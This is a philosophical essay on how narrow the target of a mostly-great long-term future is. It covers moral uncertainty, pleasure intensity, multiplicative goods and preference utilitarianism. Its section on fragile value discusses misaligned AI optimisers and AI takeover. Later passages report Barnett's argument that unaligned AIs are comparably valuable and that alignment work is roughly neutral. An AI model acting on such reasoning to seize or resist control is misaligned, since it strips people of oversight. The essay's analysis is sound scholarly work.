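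Suppose you give equal credence to two linear views. They agree about which use of resources is best, and both assign no value to idle resources. On the flat view, a typical use is 80% as good as the best. On the steep view, it is a thousandth as good. To average the views, you have to put them on a common scale by choosing a difference in value to treat as equally large on both. The obvious candidates are the difference between idle resources and a typical use, between a typical use and the best use, and between idle resources and the best use.

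| What both views agree on | Average value of a typical use | Average value of the best use | Typical use as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step from idle to best is worth 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 40% |
| The step from idle to typical is worth 1 | 1 | about 501 | 0.2% |
| The step from typical to best is worth 1 | about 2 | about 3 | 67% |

The credences and the views are the same in every row. But in the middle row the steep view almost entirely determines the result, while in the bottom row a typical use of resources is two thirds as good as the best. Under uncertainty, the combined view rates a typical use far below the best only if we compare the two views in a way that gives the steep one much higher stakes.

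Which row is right may depend on why someone holds the flat view. One person might hold it because she thinks ecstasy is only slightly better than ordinary contentment. She seems to agree with the steep view about contentment and disagree about ecstasy, which puts us in the middle row. Another might think ordinary lives are far more valuable than people realise but agree with the steep view about the best lives, which puts us in the top row.

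Moorhouse and MacAskill object to methods that fix the difference between extinction and the best feasible future. On such methods, learning that the universe is a billion times larger than we thought would cut the weight of unbounded views by a factor of a billion relative to bounded ones. This objection doesn't apply to the top row, because both views there are linear, and a larger universe raises the best feasible future by the same factor on each. But if the steep view's adherents discovered a use of matter ten times better than any they had known, the top row's method would make ordinary happiness on their view count for a tenth as much as before, which seems similarly odd.

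MacAskill and Assadi raise a problem for comparisons that let steep views dominate. They ask us to imagine being uncertain whether the most efficient use of resources is 10 times or 1,000 times as good as the average of the bottom 90% of uses. If the 1,000 view dominates although we think it less likely, we also have to consider views on which the ratio is 100,000 or 10 billion. They think it would be irrational, given how little we know, to be a hundred times more confident in a ratio of 1,000 than in one of 100,000, or a hundred times more confident in 100,000 than in 10 billion.

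Suppose we are only ten times more confident in each view than in the next larger one, and let p be our credence in the thousandfold view. That view contributes 1,000 × p to the expected value of the best use. The hundred-thousandfold view contributes 100,000 × p/10, or 10,000 × p, and the ten-billionfold view contributes 100 million × p. If the series continues, the total exceeds every finite number. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with each toss of heads and the expected winnings are infinite.

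One could accept this result and conclude that the target is even narrower than Moorhouse and MacAskill thought. MacAskill and Assadi instead take it as a sign that the method gives too much weight to views on which the upside is extreme. The result is at least awkward for anyone who hoped to set aside the flat view in favour of the steep one, since the same reasoning would then favour a steeper one still. Physical limits don't rule out even steeper views, because they restrict how much computation a star can support, not how much better one experience can be than another according to a moral view.

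Sometimes the uncertainty is factual and the problem of units doesn't arise. Someone who cares only about pleasure might think it equally likely that the best use of resources yields 1.25 times as much pleasure as typical uses or 1,000 times as much. The expected figure is about 500, and she has good reason to give the second possibility a lot of attention when she decides what to do. But the well-informed observer whose probabilities define the best feasible future would presumably know how much pleasure a unit of energy can produce. Typical uses come close to the best if the true figure is 1.25 and fall far short if it is 1,000. She should therefore be about 50% confident that the third step is true, which is not nearly enough to establish it.

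### Infinite value and trade without contact

A footnote in MacAskill's collected edition raises a different kind of counterargument, which concerns the need for scale. The argument so far assumes that people guided by a linear view would try to get as much finite value as possible out of the resources within reach. But a classical utilitarian might have one of three other aims:

- Maximise the chance of creating infinite value. A civilisation would try the most promising methods first, so each further batch of resources would add less to the chance of success.
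- Engage in acausal trade, which means cooperating with civilisations too far away to contact, each side doing what the other would want because it expects the other to reason in the same way. The most valuable partners would come first.
- Trade with beings who are running our world as a simulation, if there are any, starting with the likeliest candidates.

In each case, resources would have diminishing returns even for someone whose values are linear. Suppose that devoting one galaxy's resources to the best attempts gave a 30% chance of infinite value, and that using all the other reachable galaxies as well raised this only to 31%. If we measure futures by that chance alone, a civilisation that used one galaxy this way would achieve about 97% of what was possible.

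Moorhouse and MacAskill give two replies. First, the future would still have to be optimised for something very specific and unusual, so the view would still seem very fussy. Second, returns might not diminish. Some ways of representing infinite value, such as the hyperreal numbers, allow one infinite amount to be larger than another. A classical utilitarian would then want as much infinite value as possible, which is an ordinary linear view again.

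The second reply is stronger. If returns diminish, only a tiny share of resources has to go to the unusual purpose, and what happens to the rest hardly matters. One group in control of one galaxy out of 20 billion might be enough. This is a much weaker condition than the fourth step, which requires most available resources. It is hard to say how likely anyone is to meet it without a special effort to promote the good, though people who wanted to live forever might have their own reasons to look for infinite resources.

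Infinite value is also a problem for the scale from extinction to the best feasible future. If some future is infinitely good, any chance of it, however small, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. So no gamble between that future and extinction is exactly as good as the utopia, which violates continuity. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these ideas deserve further investigation but leave them outside the scope of their essay.

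### Fragile value

The claim that few uses come close to the best is easy to confuse with the claim that value is fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the second claim in *Value is Fragile*, arguing that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it are derived reliably and in detail from human morality. He imagines a mind that has nearly all our values but lacks our dislike of repetition, and so replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time. Another mind cares about the feeling of discovery or friendship but not about discovering anything or having friends. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks more than one value would be this disastrous to leave out, but not every value.

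He isn't particular about how people live. He says he has no problem with a galactic civilisation of beings who look nothing like him, pursue pleasures he can't empathise with, and trade in goods he can't imagine. He thinks the future looks like this if things go right.

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) defines value fragility more generally. Suppose two agents' values differ slightly, even after each has reflected on them. Value is fragile if we should expect a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values to be quite low in value by the other's. Fragility therefore concerns how two sets of values relate under intense optimisation, whereas fussiness about use concerns how a single view ranks the uses of resources that are likely to occur.

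Carlsmith's earlier essay *An even deeper atheism* sets out the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that he has seen, known as "extremal Goodhart". Two slightly different standards may agree well enough over a limited range of familiar options, but an extreme optimiser searches a much larger space, where the agreement may break down. If it does, an option's having the highest possible score on the wrong standard is no evidence of its score on the right one. We should then expect the option to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worthless.

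The emptiness of most possible arrangements matters here because an extreme optimiser with slightly wrong values might, in effect, choose at random from everything physics allows. People don't choose that way, so we could infer little from it about the societies they are likely to build. Carlsmith doesn't regard the argument as airtight, and says much more work is needed on when and why the agreement would break down.

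On the flat view, nearly everything people would do scores well, but such an optimiser could still produce a future with no value. Any society of free and happy people scores at least 0.7. Suppose a powerful AI system's values match the flat view exactly, except that it also counts lifelike but unfeeling imitations of people. If these imitations take 1% less energy than real people, the system will get the most of what it values by filling the universe with them. The future would then contain no happy people and score 0.

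The reverse combination is possible too. Suppose a hedonist thinks that the best experiences produce a billion times as much value per unit of resources as ordinary ones. On her view, value depends heavily on how resources are used. But an optimiser with a slightly different conception of pleasure might fill the universe with experiences that are 90% as good as the best by her standards. Carlsmith wonders whether this would happen, or whether utilitarians who differ slightly about optimal pleasure would find one another's ideal universes worthless.

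He also mentions cases where fragility seems not to apply. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would be fairly content with a universe of paperclips. An agent that wants at least one paperclip leaves far more room for other values than one that wants as many as possible. And an agent that cares a little about what others value may preserve much of it. He suspects that fragility requires fairly extreme optimisation, because milder efforts to promote similar values tend to lead to similar behaviour. He would not be surprised if the futures that various humans would consider ideal on reflection were "pretty great" by his own standards.

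Dividing power among several optimisers may not help. Carlsmith suggests that if one agent would turn the universe into paperclips, several agents with different goals might turn it into a mixture of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks. He notes that many people still expect a balance of power to make the problem less severe, and he would like to see a good argument for this.

Whether the flat view makes the target narrow therefore depends on which futures we count. If slightly wrong optimisers control most resources in 20% of the futures in which humanity survives, the target could be as wide as 80%, provided that the other futures expand far enough. If they control most resources in 99.5% of futures, the target is at most 0.5% wide, and the flat view makes it narrow even though it accepts every use that people would otherwise be likely to choose.

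MacAskill's definition of survival removes many of these cases. He counts permanent disempowerment, as well as extinction, as a failure to survive, so a future in which a misaligned AI system has seized control doesn't make the target narrower. The distribution D in *Beyond Existential Risk* excludes only futures with near-term extinction, so it appears to include some of these futures.

MacAskill also describes survival as avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. On a linear view, that can't be the right test for measuring how narrow the target is. A flourishing society that became permanently confined to one solar system this century would lose nearly all achievable value, so it would count as not having survived. Excluding such futures would make the target look wider only because some of the futures that fall furthest short of it were no longer counted. The narrower test, which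 excludes only extinction and disempowerment, avoids this problem.

Even on that test, some extreme optimisers remain. Carlsmith points out that people with superintelligent AI might optimise as intensely as an AI system acting on its own. Moorhouse and MacAskill's condition excludes only extra effort aimed at the best outcome as such, so a regime with a fixed ideal of its own would still count. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of people who use their resources to build endless temples to their favoured god. On the flat view, a universe full of temples with nobody in them would be worth nothing, even though the builders had survived, kept control and got exactly what they wanted.

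## How much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary ones

By stipulation, every likely use of resources is at least 70% as good as the best on the flat view. On more familiar views, such as hedonism, the gap between the best uses and ordinary ones depends on what resources can produce. MacAskill and Assadi consider the possibility that this gap is enormous (the Extremity of the Best thesis from *Beyond Existential Risk*).

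It compares the average efficiency of ordinary good uses (D*) with that of uses near the very best (D°):

mean of D* < (mean of D°) ÷ 1,000.

D* leaves out harmful uses, because enough suffering could bring the average value down to zero even if the best use were only modestly good. It also leaves out uses nearly as good as the best. If it included them, a small group of people devoted to the best use could make the thesis false. For example, if 1% of resources went to the best use, the average value would be at least 1% of the best use's value.

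### A thousandfold gap and a twofold gap

Suppose half of future resources support lives that yield 1 unit of value per unit of resources, 49% support lives that yield 5, and 1% go to the best use, which yields E. D* then has an average of about 3, so Extremity of the Best is true only if E is above about 3,000. But a civilisation that uses everything within reach to support the two ordinary kinds of life, in the same proportions, is no longer mostly great once E is above 6.

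A good future can therefore be a narrow target under a much weaker assumption than Extremity of the Best. If the value a civilisation gets from its resources falls, on average, just over half short of what the best use would give, it won't reach a mostly-great future, even if it captures everything within reach.

MacAskill and Assadi chose a demanding threshold because they were asking a different question, which was whether almost all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. A future with 10% of the best possible value would count against that claim, but it wouldn't be mostly great.

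The average over all uses doesn't by itself show how narrow the target is, because some futures may do much better than others. But it matters a great deal whether the evidence has to show that the best uses are twice as good as ordinary ones or a thousand times as good.

### Reports of extraordinary experiences

Most of the available evidence is about pleasure. Bertrand Russell wrote that love brought an ecstasy so great that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. Fyodor Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. If "a few seconds" means five, he valued a moment of that bliss at about 60 million times an average moment. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote both men but suspect that they were exaggerating, and doubt that either would have made the trade.

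Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to get numbers from a wider group. "Valence" means how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. They hypothesize that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. They contrast this with a range of ten to one or less, which a standard 0–10 happiness scale seems to assume.

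They ran a pilot survey in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid each respondent $1.75. They discarded 13 of the 110 responses as likely bots or jokes, which left 97 adults aged 21 to 64. Each person named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences, wrote a short account of the most intense of each kind, and rated them on a slider from 0 to 10. Respondents then said how many times as intense the top experience was as the runner-up.

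The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. Among the 77 people whose answers about pleasure were clear and consistent, the middle half gave ratios between 1.5 and 3.5, and the highest was 99. A few very large answers raised the mean to 6. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy had already excluded eight answers that were at least a hundredfold or purely verbal, such as "much worse", even though these favoured their hypothesis.

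If each step down from the top halved the intensity, six or seven steps would cover a range of 100 to 1, and ten would cover 1,000 to 1. But the survey measured only the first step. In a fat-tailed distribution, the gaps at the top are usually the largest, so the lower steps could be much smaller.

Taken at face value, the answers imply that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. In a Pareto distribution, a standard fat-tailed curve, the largest value is more than r times the second largest with probability r^(−α), where a lower α means a fatter tail. A median ratio of 2 gives α = 1, so half of all answers should fall between 1.33 and 4, which is close to what people reported about pleasure. With α = 1, the experience at the 99.99th percentile is 5,000 times as good as the median one, and only one experience in 5,000 is more than half as good as it. That would easily satisfy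 both the twofold and the thousandfold standard, but the calculation extrapolates from two memories per person to everything a person ever feels.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy compared the answers with simulations instead. They drew 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences for each simulated person, from either a bell curve or a log-normal distribution. The log-normal version matched the survey better at almost every point, and the match was closest with 1,000 experiences. However, they rescaled all the curves to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so they matched the pattern of the ratios but not their size. With σ = 1, the best of 1,000 log-normal experiences is typically only about 1.2 times as intense as the second best. A typical ratio of 2 would require a much fatter tail.

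The slider scores are also evidence against large ratios. Among the 64 people who used the slider consistently for pleasure, the median score was 9.6 for the best experience and 8.5 for the second best, which suggests a ratio of about 1.1. Of these people, 88% stated a larger ratio than their own scores imply. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think people compress the top of the scale, so the step from 9 to 10 may represent another tenfold increase or more. People may also exaggerate when asked for a multiple. A universe full of second-best pleasures is almost 90% as good as one full of the best if the slider is right, but about half as good, and so on the borderline of mostly great, if the stated ratios are right.

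This pilot is too small to deserve much weight. Of the 77 people with usable ratios for pleasure, 13 gave their second most intense experience a higher score than their most intense one. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy worry about hyperbole, poor numeracy and unreliable memory, and recommend a larger survey. The Qualia Research Institute, which approved the survey's funding and ethics, is not neutral, since its *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* argues for the same long-tailed distribution.

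### Pleasure per unit of energy

Even perfect data on how intense experiences are would not be enough for a linear hedonist. She wants the most pleasure per unit of resources, which also depends on how many resources each experience uses.

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) considered computers that could emulate animal nervous systems using much less energy. One could use such computers to build hedonium or its painful opposite, "dolorium". He argued that a joule could produce as many units of pleasure as of pain, and he raised the possibility of pleasures far more intense than any we know. Knutsson (2017) disputes other parts of Shulman's post but accepts that someone could produce beings who feel more pleasure and pain than humans can.

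Differences in energy efficiency can create a vast gap between the best and ordinary uses of resources, even without any unusual experiences. If a digital mind feels exactly what a contented person feels but uses a thousandth of the energy, it produces a thousand times as much pleasure per unit of energy. But the best uses should be compared with likely ones, and people have ordinary reasons to want cheap and efficient hardware. If nearly every future society adopts it, ordinary uses benefit as much as the best ones, so the saving doesn't widen the gap. A large gap would remain if many people preferred to stay biological.

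The share of resources that future people use for things other than experience could matter just as much. Suppose a civilisation has the best hardware and feels the best pleasures, but uses 60% of its energy for monuments, spare capacity and travel. If none of that adds any pleasure, the civilisation scores only 0.4 on a hedonistic linear view, even if it fills the reachable universe. People's interest in things besides pleasure would be enough to cause this shortfall, even if ecstasy were not far better than ordinary pleasure.

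### Psychophysics and the case for a smaller range

MacAskill and Assadi also give evidence against a fat tail. Under the Weber–Fechner law, the felt intensity of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its physical intensity, so each tenfold increase in the stimulus raises the felt intensity by the same amount. Our perception of light, sound and weight roughly follows this pattern. If pleasure does too, even huge increases in whatever causes it will make it only a little stronger.

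They cite research by the psychologists Rotem Berkovich and Nachshon Meiran as some indication that it does. Their first study, *Pleasant Emotional Feelings Follow One of the Most Basic Psychophysical Laws*, argued that we become aware of emotions much as we do of ordinary sensations. According to PsyPost's *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law*, participants who looked at pictures judged the intensity of their feelings less accurately as those feelings became more pleasant. Unpleasant feelings didn't show this pattern.

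The follow-up, Berkovich and Meiran's *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber's Law* (2024), traced the difference to the wording of the question. When the researchers asked about positive feeling, pleasantness followed Weber's law and unpleasantness didn't, and the results reversed when they asked about negative feeling. All the participants were undergraduates without depression.

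Weber's law is weaker than a logarithmic law of pleasure. It says that the smallest difference we can notice grows in proportion to the intensity we start from. Gustav Fechner derived the logarithm by also assuming that every just-noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation. Someone can accept Weber's law for emotions and reject that assumption. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy make a similar point about pain. A person in agony may notice only a large percentage increase, but smaller increases may still hurt.

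MacAskill and Assadi suggest another way to reconcile the two sets of evidence. Pleasure might grow logarithmically within each kind of experience, while some kinds are vastly better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, but either could be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

If pleasure in general did rise with the logarithm of input, the most intense experiences might not be the best use of resources. Suppose an input of 10 gives a mind 1 unit of pleasure and an input of 1,000 gives it 3. Dividing the 1,000 among 100 minds would produce 100 units of pleasure, provided that the minds themselves took few resources to create and sustain. A hedonist would then want many mild pleasures, and ordinary happy lives might be closer to the best use than stories of ecstasy suggest.

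### Ten good years or a chance of something better

Intuitions about trade-offs offer a more direct test. MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to imagine ten guaranteed years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of their lives, and to compare them with two alternatives:

- a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten neutral years, in which one would on average be indifferent between living and being unconscious;
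- three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years.

They find that the guaranteed years seem better in both cases, or at least not clearly worse. Anyone who agrees and cares only about expected total wellbeing must think the best possible experience is less than 1,000 times as good as the best moments of her life. The second choice raises this limit slightly, to about 1,200, because three days are about 1/1,200 of ten years. It also involves no risk, so dislike of gambling can't fully explain these judgments.

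This is some evidence against Extremity of the Best, but the choices use the best moments of a life as their baseline, whereas D* is an average over ordinary good uses. Suppose your best moments are 50 times as good as your ordinary ones, and the best possible experience is 100 times as good as your best moments. You should then choose the guaranteed years both times, even though the best possible experience is 5,000 times as good as your ordinary moments.

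The choices also don't show that likely uses are at least half as good as the best ones. To test that, we could replace the 0.1% chance with an even chance. Someone who preferred an even chance of ten perfect years to the guaranteed ones would be judging the best possible experience to be more than twice as good as anything she has felt. She could consistently judge this and still turn down both of the original alternatives. If she were right, and the better experiences took no more resources to produce, a universe of peak human experiences would not be mostly great on a linear hedonistic view.

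MacAskill and Assadi's own straw polls come closer to testing this. In those polls, people generally wouldn't accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experience. But as MacAskill and Assadi say, people may refuse simply because they don't want to die.

### What evolution leaves open

We have reason to distrust human intuitions about the best possible experience, because nobody has had it. We also didn't evolve to feel good. MacAskill and Assadi point out that terrible pain is much easier to induce in humans than rapturous joy. Their explanation is that a predator can reduce an animal's future offspring to zero within minutes, but nothing can increase them by a comparable amount so quickly, so avoiding injury was more urgent than seizing any single opportunity. Minds with a different history might feel joy as intense as our worst suffering.

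The argument removes a reason for thinking that human pleasure is near the limit, but it doesn't show where the limit is. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises a more basic doubt. If we are motivated mainly to satisfy needs and desires that bother us, perhaps nothing is better than perfect contentment, and no pleasure matches the worst pain. Some Epicureans similarly held that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. Comparisons with other animals don't yet help much because, according to Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species*, we have no good way to measure intensity of experience across species.

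People with no interest in maximising the good could also escape the limits evolution set on pleasure. If they could redesign their own minds, many would presumably choose to enjoy life more. Higher limits might therefore raise the value of ordinary uses of resources along with that of the best use, and widen the gap between them only if most people stopped well below those limits.

Other theories of wellbeing are even harder to assess. Suppose wellbeing consists in getting what you want, and we create a being that wants a wonderful life far more intensely than anyone wants anything today. MacAskill and Assadi ask whether this being would gain enormously more than we would from a wonderful life, or would simply be worse off than us if we both had an ordinary good life. The answer depends on how we compare the strength of desires between minds. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, they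 see no obvious way to tell whether enjoying a sunset is worth more or less than a thousandth of the deepest response to beauty any mind could have.

All this explains their agnosticism about Extremity of the Best. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more confident in *No Easy Eutopia*, where they call the distribution of value over likely uses "probably sufficiently fat-tailed" that even a universe-spanning civilisation of free and happy beings would fall far short. MacAskill co-wrote both works, which raises the question of how far they really disagree.

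Much of the difference comes from the two works discussing gaps of different sizes. Someone can be agnostic about a factor of a thousand and quite sure of a factor of two. But the two works also treat much the same evidence differently. Both cite the 2023 survey and the passages from Russell and Dostoevsky, but only the later paper sets psychophysics and the ten-year choices against them. *No Easy Eutopia* adds comparisons with the citations of scientific papers, the value for money of consumer goods and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes, all of which seem to be fat-tailed. These comparisons mostly concern means rather than ends. One health programme can be far more cost-effective than another because of how a disease spreads and what a drug costs, which tells us little about how much better one life can be than another.

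For a hedonist, the best uses of resources still seem likely to be more than twice as good as ordinary ones, even without extraordinary ecstasy. Future people could choose less efficient hardware, feel less pleasure than they might, and spend resources on things that nobody experiences. If each of these removes a quarter of the possible value, 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.42, remains. For someone who values several different goods, whether losses multiply like this depends on how the goods combine.

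### Several goods at once

The factors in Moorhouse and MacAskill's multiplicative toy model might be goods such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones could then fall far short of ideal, and so could a future of happy, very diverse drones engineered to serve. MacAskill gives the example of six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02 because one score is close to zero.

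Now suppose there are five independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1. The average product is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. The chance that the product is above some level t is

1 − t × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24), where x = −ln t.

Setting this probability to 0.001 gives the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, which Moorhouse and MacAskill use as the best feasible future in the model. A mostly-great future needs half of that, about 0.24, and the formula gives about a 1.6% chance of reaching it. Their general definition of the best feasible future uses the 99.99th percentile, which raises the benchmark to 0.64 and lowers the chance to 0.6%. Whether the chance falls below their illustrative 1% therefore depends on which percentile is used.

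The result is very different if we average the five scores, or if we multiply them but assume they always rise and fall together.

| How the five scores behave | Mean value | 99.9th percentile | Chance of reaching half of it | Same, with the 99.99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Independent, averaged | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% | 62% |
| Perfectly correlated, multiplied | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% | 13% |

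All three rows are compatible with a linear view. Let g be the five scores combined, and suppose that a civilisation using an amount R of resources has value R × g. In every row, the maximum value is then R, because g can't exceed 1, and doubling the resources doubles the value that is possible. If every future captures the same share of resources, futures differ in value only through g. Someone who averages the goods and someone who multiplies them can want more resources equally strongly, yet the first will think most futures are mostly great and the second will think almost none are. A bounded view could also use either rule.

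The first two rows represent different moral views, but the first and third differ only in their assumptions about how the world works. The factors might be correlated if one thing, such as how carefully people reflect before making lasting decisions, largely determined how well a future did on all of them. Perfect correlation is unrealistic, but partial correlation would put the answer between 1.6% and 13%.

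A good future can be a narrow target even if Extremity of the Best is false. In the model with five multiplied factors, very few futures are mostly great. But if we treat the model's scores as the distribution D, ordinary uses are on average about a thirtieth as good as those near the top, and the thesis requires them to be less than a thousandth as good. It would take about ten such factors to make the thesis true.

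Neither multiplying nor averaging seems right for every good. Under averaging, a civilisation that scored 1 on four factors and 0 on conscious experience would get 0.8, which is hard to believe if nobody is there to benefit from the other four. Multiplying has the opposite problem, because it makes a free, happy and just civilisation with no cultural diversity exactly as good as extinction. A more plausible view might treat one good as essential and let the others make up for one another. If we multiply the essential good's score by the average of the other four, about 20% of futures reach half the value at the 99.9th percentile, and about 15% reach half the value at the 99.99th.

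The chance of a mostly-great future also falls as the number of factors grows. With independent scores multiplied together, and using the 99.99th percentile, the chance is 50% for one factor, 16% for two, 4% for three, 1.5% for four and 0.6% for five. With perfectly correlated scores, it would take about seventy factors to bring the chance below 1%.

*No Easy Eutopia* lists many things people could get wrong, from how they treat digital minds to how they divide up space, but several of these are errors only on particular moral views. For example, a universe of blissful minds without friendship or knowledge is a disaster on some theories of wellbeing and ideal on others. Someone who holds one view should count as factors only the items that matter on that view, and there may be far fewer of them than the list suggests.

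She should also ask how badly each is likely to go. In the model, a score of 0.05 is as likely as one of 0.95, but wealth and technology might reliably prevent the worst failures. If every score fell between 0.9 and 1, the product of five factors would be at least 0.59, and every future would be mostly great.

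## Impartial views that want more without limit but accept many uses

The flat view is linear but accepts every likely use of resources. It is invented, but several views that people hold may resemble it. Some utilitarians want as many satisfied preferences as possible and don't mind what the preferences are for. The chemist Michael Mautner wants as much life as possible, and counts algae as well as people. Others want civilisation to keep growing, whoever or whatever carries it on. People with these views would welcome many futures that most of us would find very strange.

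### Many kinds of use, many levels of efficiency

Suppose a stamp collector likes all stamps equally and wants as many as her budget allows. She still has good reason to care about price, because if she buys stamps at ten dollars each when others cost one, she ends up with a tenth as many as she could have had.

A linear view can be open-minded about kinds and strict about cost in the same way. Let w be the value of one unit of whatever the view counts, such as a satisfied preference or a kilogram of living matter, and let c be the resources needed to produce it. The value-efficiency of a use is then

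e = w ÷ c.

A view accepts many kinds of use if w is about the same for many different things. It accepts many efficiencies only if w ÷ c is about the same for most of the likely uses. The first doesn't imply the second, because equally valuable things can take very different amounts of resources to produce. If someone could produce the valued unit with a tenth of the resources it ordinarily takes, ordinary uses have a q of 0.1, and a civilisation that fills the reachable universe with them loses 90% of the achievable value, even if the view accepts every kind of thing it has made.

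This objection doesn't apply to the flat view, because its formula sets value per unit of resources directly. It applies more strongly to views that count things, though these still allow for some inefficiency. On such views, a civilisation that uses everything within reach is mostly great as long as it uses less than twice the minimum resources needed for each thing counted. For each candidate, we therefore need to know how much the resources needed per thing could vary.

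### Satisfied preferences, whoever has them

Preference utilitarians think that a being's life goes well to the extent that the being gets what it wants. The total version values an outcome by adding up all satisfied preferences and subtracting the frustrated ones, weighted by their strength. Two similar galaxies can contain twice as many satisfied preferences as one, so the view is linear. It also allows a very wide range of uses, because satisfying a desire to collect bottle tops counts as much as satisfying an equally strong desire to write symphonies.

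In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett (2024) applies this reasoning to AI systems that don't share human preferences. He argues that a total utilitarian has no special attachment to human preferences, and that AI systems will probably satisfy their own preferences whether or not these match ours. He concludes that technical work to make AI share human preferences is "plausibly approximately neutral" from a total utilitarian perspective. He doesn't find a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch significantly more worthy, in itself, than an AI's desire to make a paperclip. Fulfilling either desire could bring real satisfaction to the being that has it.

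A hedonist would add that the AI must be conscious. Barnett thinks this is likely. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, which suggests that consciousness evolved more than once. Most theories of consciousness also don't appeal to anything unique to biology. Barnett doubts, too, that humans would do much better by utilitarian standards. Few people are total utilitarians, and many would rather preserve natural habitats than convert them to support more happy beings. He writes in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that he views unaligned AIs as having "comparable moral value to humans".

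Barnett compares human and AI civilisations with each other, which doesn't show how either compares with the best feasible future. If humans and AI systems would each get 1% of the possible value out of the stars, Barnett would be right that the two futures are comparably valuable, but neither would be close to mostly great.

One of his own arguments depends on efficiency. He points out in the comments that humans who kept control might remain a small population with very high incomes, and that a far larger population of AIs, each consuming less, could then be better by utilitarian standards. Anyone who accepts this must think that a few rich lives are a poor use of resources compared with many that each consume less. So a total utilitarian can be completely impartial between humans and machines and still think that most of what either would do is very wasteful.

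Ryan, a commenter in the same thread, expects nearly all value to come from agents who deliberately try to create it, since value can be "extremely dense in computation" compared with what arises as a side effect of economic activity. He thinks ten billion people satisfying their own desires would be "radically inefficient" at producing moral value. Even if two agents set out to create good experiences, he guesses that one agent's universe could easily contain one hundredth as much goodness per unit of computation by the other's standards, which would give that universe a score of 0.01.

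Barnett replies that an AI's happiness counts just as much if the AI created it for selfish reasons. This is true for a utilitarian, but motives affect how many happy beings there are. An agent that wants only its own satisfaction has little reason to fill a second galaxy with other satisfied minds. Barnett also suggests that AIs could hold more moral value per unit of matter than humans because designers could make them very compact. If so, AI civilisations would have an advantage over biological ones, but both would have to meet a higher standard, set by the most compact design possible.

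Another commenter, Rohin, offers a toy model with a million possible sets of values, one of them his own. Humans hold a sample that includes his, while an unaligned AI's sample is random. If humans hold a thousand sets with equal weight, his values get a weight of 1/1,000 in a human future and an expected weight of 1/1,000,000 in an AI future. He concludes that human control looks much better. But if weight stands for a share of resources, and only resources guided by his values do any good by his standards, even the human future scores only 0.001 out of a possible 1. Both futures therefore miss the target in Rohin's model, although he and Barnett disagree about which is better.

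### What a contented successor does with the stars

Barnett contrasts his view with that of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano suspects that these people picture AI as something like a child. He thinks it would be just as accurate to picture a corporation, and he imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some strange analogue of profit.

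Christiano distinguishes whether an AI's welfare matters from whether we should be glad to see its preferences satisfied, and he thinks the second question matters most for the long-run future. On a large scale, the distinction makes a great difference even to a preference utilitarian, who is glad whenever any being that matters gets what it wants. Suppose a single conscious AI wants paperclips, turns 20 billion galaxies into paperclips, and is delighted. Its welfare matters and it has what it wants, but the universe contains only one satisfied mind. Unless its satisfaction somehow grows in proportion to the number of paperclips, a total preference utilitarian should regard this future as almost entirely wasted.

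Christiano still believes that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His test is whether he would rather give the AI control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI, so a good successor's future must be worth more than 90% of an aligned AI's. He guessed that 25% of the expected value lost by building an unaligned AI might be recovered because the AI flourishes on its own terms, although he thought further reflection could change that figure to nothing or to above 90%. So even someone sympathetic to alien successors doesn't treat them all as about equally good. He also prefers an aligned AI where possible, since it leaves people free to keep thinking before they do anything irreversible.

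### Minds that are easy to please

For total preference utilitarians, the most resource-efficient way to produce satisfaction may be to create beings who want very little. A mind whose only wish is for the sky to stay dark needs no possessions, no company and hardly any energy beyond what keeps it running. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future people could engineer themselves and their children to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances", and that the future could lose most of its value this way without anyone noticing. But if every satisfied preference counts, whatever it is for and however the being came to have it, such engineering might be close to the best use of resources.

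Suppose an ordinary person's satisfied life takes ten times as many resources as the life of one of these beings, and both lives count equally. A universe full of ordinary people who have everything they want then scores 0.1. If the ratio is a million, it scores one millionth. The preference utilitarian objects only to the resources it takes to sustain ordinary people and satisfy their preferences, not to what they prefer.

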